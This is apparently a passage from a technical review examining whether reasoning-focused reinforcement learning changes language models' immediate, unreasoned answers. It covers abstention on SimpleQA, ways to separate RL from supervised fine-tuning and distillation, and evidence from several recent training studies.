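| o4-mini | Yes | 99% | 24% | 75% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Yes | 48% | 22% | 26% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Yes | 42% | 11% | 31% | 26% |

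The reasoning models could recall related facts in hidden tokens before replying. GPT-4o and gpt-5-main could do so only in the visible reply, and replies to short factual questions usually start with the answer. The card does not include SimpleQA scores for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 at minimal effort.

The two mini models show how much the willingness to guess matters. Accuracy fell from 24% for o4-mini to 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which could look like a small loss of knowledge. But the newer model left 52% of the questions unanswered, compared with 1% for o4-mini. If it had guessed on all of those and got a share g of them right, its accuracy would have been:

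22% + 52% × g

If the newer model had guessed on the questions it skipped, it would have matched o4-mini's accuracy by getting 4% of those guesses right, and reached about 27% by getting a tenth of them right. The two-point drop is therefore not evidence that the newer model knows less. Accuracy among attempted answers nearly doubled, from 24% to 46%, but this could overstate the newer model's knowledge, because it may have skipped mostly the questions it would have got wrong.

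Guessing cannot explain o3's lead over GPT-4o. GPT-4o left only 4% of the questions unanswered, and answering all of those correctly would have raised its score to 48%, below o3's 54%. The extra correct answers could come from reasoning before the reply, different training or a different base model.

The difference between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main is too small to interpret with confidence. gpt-5-main answered about two percentage points more questions correctly and five points fewer incorrectly, and it declined slightly more often. OpenAI does not describe either model as trained to reason through RL, so comparing them would not test the effect of reasoning RL even if the difference were larger.

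The same caution applies to any test at minimal effort, such as FRAMES, where GPT-5 declined to answer most questions. In a before-and-after test of immediate recall, the prompt should require both models to answer every question, even if only with a guess.

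## Separating reinforcement learning from added supervised data

Developers usually combine reasoning RL with other training, so released models seldom show how RL alone affected immediate answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by training several copies of one model in different ways on the same questions. A few recent studies have done this, and some also tested answers given without written reasoning.

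### Rival explanations

If a reasoning model gives better or worse immediate answers than an earlier version, at least five things besides reasoning RL could be responsible.

| Explanation | How it could change immediate answers | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Extra supervised examples | The model learns facts or methods from the examples | Compare versions from just before and just after RL, or train another copy with SFT |
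| Direct-answer examples mixed in later | The model practices answering without reasoning | Test it before the developer adds them |
| Distillation | The model picks up knowledge from a stronger teacher | Train only on responses the model wrote itself |
| Exposure to test-like questions | The model remembers answers, as with contaminated mathematics tests | Use new questions and remove overlapping facts |
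| Format effect | The model becomes more or less likely to begin with an answer | Force the first token and count invalid replies |

Supervised examples can account for nearly all of the change between a base model and its RL-trained version. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* includes a test of how well four public versions of OLMo-2-7B recall information from a prompt. The base model failed 194 times out of 400. Failures fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after training on preferred responses, and 48 after RL. Comparing only the base and final models would show 146 fewer failures, but not that only one of those came at the RL stage.

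*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports a larger role for RL in long factual texts, where the RL stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct raised the share of claims that sources supported. But SFT alone, using examples matched to the base model's existing knowledge, produced a higher share than any official version.

Distillation can also have large effects. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models on one set of responses or the other, without RL. The table shows the average scores of students trained on 1.3 million general prompts.

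| Student size and training | Open-ended mathematics | Multiple-choice general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, ordinary responses | 17.7 | 49.6 |
| 0.5B, reasoning responses | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| 7B, ordinary responses | 45.0 | 79.1 |
| 7B, reasoning responses | 66.3 | 84.2 |

Training the 7B student to imitate reasoning raised its mathematics score by 21 points, a gain that someone comparing released models could easily attribute to RL. The same training lowered the smallest student's score on general multiple-choice questions by six points. These differences include the benefit of writing out reasoning before answering, which the students trained on reasoning did at test time. Students trained on a shuffled mixture with 25–50% reasoning examples improved substantially at mathematics while still writing short replies. This result is more relevant to immediate answers, although the short replies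 could contain some working.

Adding examples without long reasoning to the fine-tuning data can make the score measured before RL misleading. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on different data and then gave each the same RL training. One copy learned from 152,000 long reasoning examples, and another from those examples plus 421,000 brief solutions written by people.

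| Supervised data | AIME 2024 before RL | AIME 2024 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 73.3% | 82.0% |
| Long reasoning and brief solutions, mixed | 45.5% | 87.5% |

RL appears to add 9 points in one case and 42 in the other, even though the RL stage was identical. The mixed model started low largely because it sometimes skipped its reasoning or formatted its answer inconsistently. RL quickly corrected the format, and accuracy rose at the same time. Both scores come from tests that allow written reasoning, but inconsistent formatting before RL could also make a test of immediate answers overstate the gain.

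### One starting model and two kinds of training

A better design starts from a single checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. Researchers train one copy with SFT and another with reasoning RL, using the same questions. They then test the starting model and both trained copies on new questions, first with a forced immediate answer and then with room for written reasoning. Suppose they get these invented scores:

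| Model | Immediate answers | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 50% |
| After SFT | 33% | 58% |
| After RL | 36% | 70% |

The RL run raised immediate accuracy by six points, and SFT on the same questions raised it by three. Training on these questions, by any method, might therefore explain half the gain. The researchers can attribute the three-point lead over SFT to RL specifically, meaning that the model practiced on its own scored attempts instead of imitating solutions. The full six points are the effect of the whole RL run, including the questions it used.

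If the researchers had instead trained a single copy with SFT and then RL, the RL stage would have raised the score from 33% to 36%, a three-point effect on a model that had already been through SFT.

With written reasoning (second column), the RL copy leads the SFT copy by 12 points, compared with three points for immediate answers. The gap between a model's two scores is 20 points for the starting model and 34 for the RL copy, even though the RL copy's immediate answers improved. A wider gap therefore does not mean that immediate answers got worse.

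A three-point lead could also be due to chance, so the researchers should use many questions and repeat each kind of training several times.

Training the SFT copy on bare answers would give it practice that the RL copy never gets, in the exact format of the immediate test. Worked solutions match reasoning RL more closely, and solutions the model wrote itself are best because they keep a teacher's knowledge out of the comparison.

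The SFT copy also needs enough training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on long reasoning about mathematics often got worse in other subjects before they got better. In two runs of 640 steps each, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 46.8% on GPQA Diamond after one pass through 20,480 examples and 59.9% after eight passes through about 2,500 examples. An SFT copy could therefore score 13 points lower just because of its training schedule.

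Poor examples can do similar damage. The same base model scored 61.8% on MMLU-Pro, 74.4% after SFT on long reasoning that ended in correct answers, and 59.0% after SFT on NuminaMath, a public set of worked solutions of uneven quality. An RL model would outscore the NuminaMath model even if RL had no effect.

Finally, the immediate-answer test must prevent the model from reasoning in its reply, which non-thinking mode does not do. Qwen3-8B learned to reason in its replies during RL in non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues tested what it had learned by multiplying the change in its weights. When they tripled the change, 51% of replies contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although the model had never opened one. The marker appeared near the end of the reply, as it does in thinking mode. Accuracy on AIME problems approached the original model's 74% in thinking mode but never exceeded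 it.

### RL on immediate factual answers

*Beyond Reasoning* gives the clearest comparison of SFT and RL on immediate answers, although it did not use reasoning RL. The researchers asked three instruct models factual questions and told them to answer briefly without reasoning. They then trained copies of each model in several ways, including RL with GRPO and a reward only for correct answers.

To make sure the models weren't just remembering answers from training, the researchers looked for test questions similar to the training questions. They removed any that asked for the same fact, using a language model to check each match.

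| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.4 | 49.4 | 17.0 | 4.2 |
| SFT on correct answers | 23.7 | 51.8 | 22.1 | 4.0 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 27.0 | 53.7 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| RL | 34.1 | 59.9 | 22.3 | 3.9 |

On Natural Questions, RL raised accuracy by 12.7 points and SFT raised it by 2.3. By the reasoning of the constructed example, the 10.4-point difference may be credited to RL. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% with RL and fell slightly with SFT. Larger models also gained, with Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rising from 34.6% to 49.6%. Training on one set of questions also improved accuracy on others, except where SimpleQA was involved.

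RL did not always have a clear advantage. On PopQA, SFT raised Qwen's score almost as much as RL did. On SimpleQA, no method helped, probably because the models gave so few correct answers that RL had little to reward.

Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, collected repeatedly during training, recovered less than half of the RL gain on Natural Questions. The researchers conclude that learning from wrong answers matters as well. RL also outperformed SFT in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on unseen facts, but the models in that experiment could write at length before answering.

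#### Facts the model already had

To find out where the gains came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from the original model. They then looked at the questions for which its most likely answer was wrong. The RL model correctly answered about 52% of those where the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and about 84% of those where it had appeared in at least 65. It got 6–13% right even when the correct answer had never appeared.

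The pattern was similar when the researchers allowed several attempts. On Natural Questions, the RL models needed only one or two attempts to match what the original models achieved in 16 or 32. By 256 attempts the gap had narrowed substantially, and the original models could usually reach the same facts. RL therefore seems to have made stored facts easier to produce rather than teaching the models new ones.

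The hardest training questions were the most useful. Training only on questions whose answers had never appeared in 128 samples recovered 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for the easiest questions. Although GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that are all wrong, these hard questions can still produce correct answers during training. An answer with a 0.5% chance per attempt has about an even chance of not appearing in 128 attempts, but it will probably appear at some point during training, and RL can then reinforce it.

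#### Grading and hidden working

Some of the improvement may come from grading. A language model graded the answers both during RL and in the final test, and the researchers compared 200 of its judgments with those of human graders. Whenever they disagreed, the model had rejected an answer that people accepted. Agreement rose from 89% before RL to 95% after, so about six points of the measured gain could come from answers becoming easier to recognize as correct, though the sample is too small to be sure.

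The models could also have learned to include some reasoning in their replies, since the only safeguard against this was an instruction in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues found that GRPO favors replies that look more like reasoning, at least in mathematics. But telling the original models to reason step by step improved accuracy much less than RL did. A little extra reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

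The experiment shows that RL can train immediate answers when it rewards them. It is not evidence that reasoning RL also trains them, because reasoning RL never rewards immediate answers. The missing test would use the same questions and starting models, let the models reason during training, and force them to answer immediately afterward.

### RL with and without reasoning

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* comes closer to this missing test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as transforming a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku. One copy reasoned before answering. Another had to answer immediately because the researchers put the tag that opens an answer directly after the question. All other settings were the same.

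They also measured how much the first copy relied on its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token, forced an answer, and compared the probability of the model's answer at that point with its probability after the full text. The average difference is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR):

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

T is the number of reasoning tokens, and p_k is the probability of the answer after the first k of them, so p_T is its probability at the end. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows with the difference between them. A second score measures whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

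On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the copy trained without reasoning did about as well as the copy trained to reason, with final accuracy 5.3 percentage points higher on average. On the remaining tasks, the copy trained to reason scored 18 points higher. Most of what the model learned from RL on the first group of tasks therefore did not require written reasoning, while on the others reasoning helped a lot.

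Each copy answered in the way it had been trained to, so this comparison alone doesn't show how well the reasoning copy would answer immediately. The CIR scores give some indication, because the researchers conclude that when CIR is close to zero, the model has effectively chosen its answer before it starts to reason. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. If accuracy also rose on one of these tasks, the model's immediate answers must have improved, even though it was trained to reason first.

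This seems to have happened on eight tasks the researchers studied further. Average accuracy rose during RL to about 30%, while CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05. This is some of the best available evidence that reasoning RL can improve immediate answers, although it is indirect. CIR can be low even when the answer's probability changes considerably. With natural logarithms, for example, CIR would be 0.1 if that probability were 50% throughout the reasoning and 90% at the end. The improvement is also specific to the kinds of puzzle the model practiced, so it may not carry over to other questions.

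A small amount of SFT changed this result. Before RL, the researchers fine-tuned the model on up to 512 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. With 64 or more examples, CIR reached about 0.4 by the end of RL, meaning the model now relied on what it wrote, and accuracy on the eight tasks also ended higher. The same RL procedure can therefore affect immediate answers differently depending on the earlier SFT. Developers often fine-tune reasoning models on hundreds of thousands of such examples, so released models may behave more like the fine-tuned model than the one that had only RL.

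### Accuracy without reasoning during training

Tang and colleagues directly measured a model's accuracy without reasoning as RL progressed, which few studies have done. They studied next-token reasoning, in which a model reads part of a text, reasons about what comes next and earns a reward for predicting it correctly. The texts were worked solutions to mathematics problems. The model had already been fine-tuned on long reasoning, and RL used the tokens hardest to predict from the preceding text.

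At several points in training, the researchers tested 2,048 of these tokens with and without reasoning.

| Prediction of the next token | Start of RL | End of RL |
|---|---|---|
| After reasoning | 29% | 55% |
| Without reasoning | About 48% | About 48% |

Predictions after reasoning improved by 26 points, while direct predictions stayed level throughout. With 2,048 tokens, each score is uncertain by about two points either way, so a large change in direct predictions would have been visible. Reasoning RL can thus greatly improve a model's predictions after reasoning without changing its direct predictions.

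The result may not apply to ordinary questions. Predicting the next word of a solution is much like pretraining, which had already given the model a lot of practice at direct prediction. Reasoning also made predictions worse at the start, so 19 of the 26 points gained only brought predictions with reasoning up to the level of direct prediction. By the end, the model mostly wrote short, formulaic completions, which is not how reasoning models usually work on hard problems.

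Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, found the opposite pattern in models that learned to reason before each action in a multi-step task. The tasks included science experiments, software tool use and simulated household chores. To test the models without reasoning, the researchers began each reply with the tag that opens an action.

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), immediate actions became more accurate along with actions chosen after reasoning. Reasoning continued to help, but its advantage did not grow. The researchers suggest this is because the prompt, which includes the instructions and everything that has happened so far, is much longer than the reasoning. About 80% of the model's attention went to the prompt when it wrote an action, so training on the action also strengthened the direct link from prompt to action.

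To test this explanation, they trained on only the reasoning, not the action, in 30% of the examples. The advantage of reasoning over immediate action then generally grew in the household and science tasks. Reasoning RL might strengthen direct answers in the same way, because it rewards the final answer's tokens along with the reasoning.

However, the accuracy results come from SFT. For RL, the researchers report a related trend from another test. When they replaced the model's reasoning with text that supported a different action, later versions more often kept the action they would have chosen without reasoning. This shows that the models relied more on the prompt, but not that their immediate actions were more accurate.

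The effect may also be weak for ordinary questions, which have short prompts. On MATH, GPQA and the medical test MedQA, immediate answers did not agree with reasoned answers more often as training progressed. The flat result in Tang and colleagues' test and the rise in this one may therefore both be correct, because the two kinds of task give the model very different amounts of text before it starts to reason.

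### Exchanging the reasoning and the answers

Another way to locate the effect of RL is to have one version of a model answer from another version's reasoning. Li, Pang and Yu (2026), in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with RL on MATH problems, and separately on ExpertQA, a set of open-ended questions from specialists. They had the original model continue from the trained model's reasoning, and vice versa.

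| Reasoning from | Answer from | MATH accuracy | ExpertQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 55.0% | 0.184 |
| Trained | Original | 62.6% | 0.185 |
| Original | Trained | 62.5% | 0.215 |
| Trained | Trained | 64.2% | 0.218 |

On ExpertQA, where another model scored the quality of the replies, nearly all the gain came from the trained model's answers. Its reasoning helped the original model no more than the original model's own reasoning did. RL had mainly taught the trained model to write replies that the scoring model preferred, and that preference might reflect the replies' style as much as their content.

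On MATH, using the trained model's reasoning added 7.6 points and using its answers added about 7.5, although the researchers describe reasoning as the decisive factor. Using both added only 9.2 points, so the two gains must largely overlap. For example, the trained model may avoid mistakes in its reasoning that it could also correct in its answer.

RL therefore changed what the model writes after its reasoning as well as the reasoning itself. This doesn't show whether its immediate answers improved, because even the answers in the third row followed a full reasoning text and could include further working. Repeating the exchange with an empty reasoning block and a forced answer would test immediate answers.

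### Open checkpoint series

Researchers can run the missing tests without training new models, since several developers publish versions from different training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the most complete series. Its reasoning model, Think, went through SFT, then training on preferred responses, then RL on about 105,000 prompts.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* runs all three Think versions with an empty reasoning block. Comparing the last two versions this way isolates the RL stage if the model must also begin its reply with the answer. Olmo's Instruct model is unsuitable as a "before" model because its SFT started from a version of Think that had already learned from long reasoning.

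The versions trained with RL directly from the base model had no earlier SFT. There are four, one each for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mixture. Testing all of them could show whether immediate answers change only on the kind of task that RL rewarded.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of RL. Its first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also trained simple classifiers to tell early checkpoints from late ones by their internal activations. The classifiers did little better than chance on the reasoning steps, but at the final answer token they scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

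RL thus changed the model's processing much more at the point where it states its answer than at the steps before it. That change might also affect immediate answers, or it might depend on having the worked solution in the context. Forcing immediate answers from the same 13 checkpoints would distinguish between these possibilities and show whether any change came gradually or only at the start of training.
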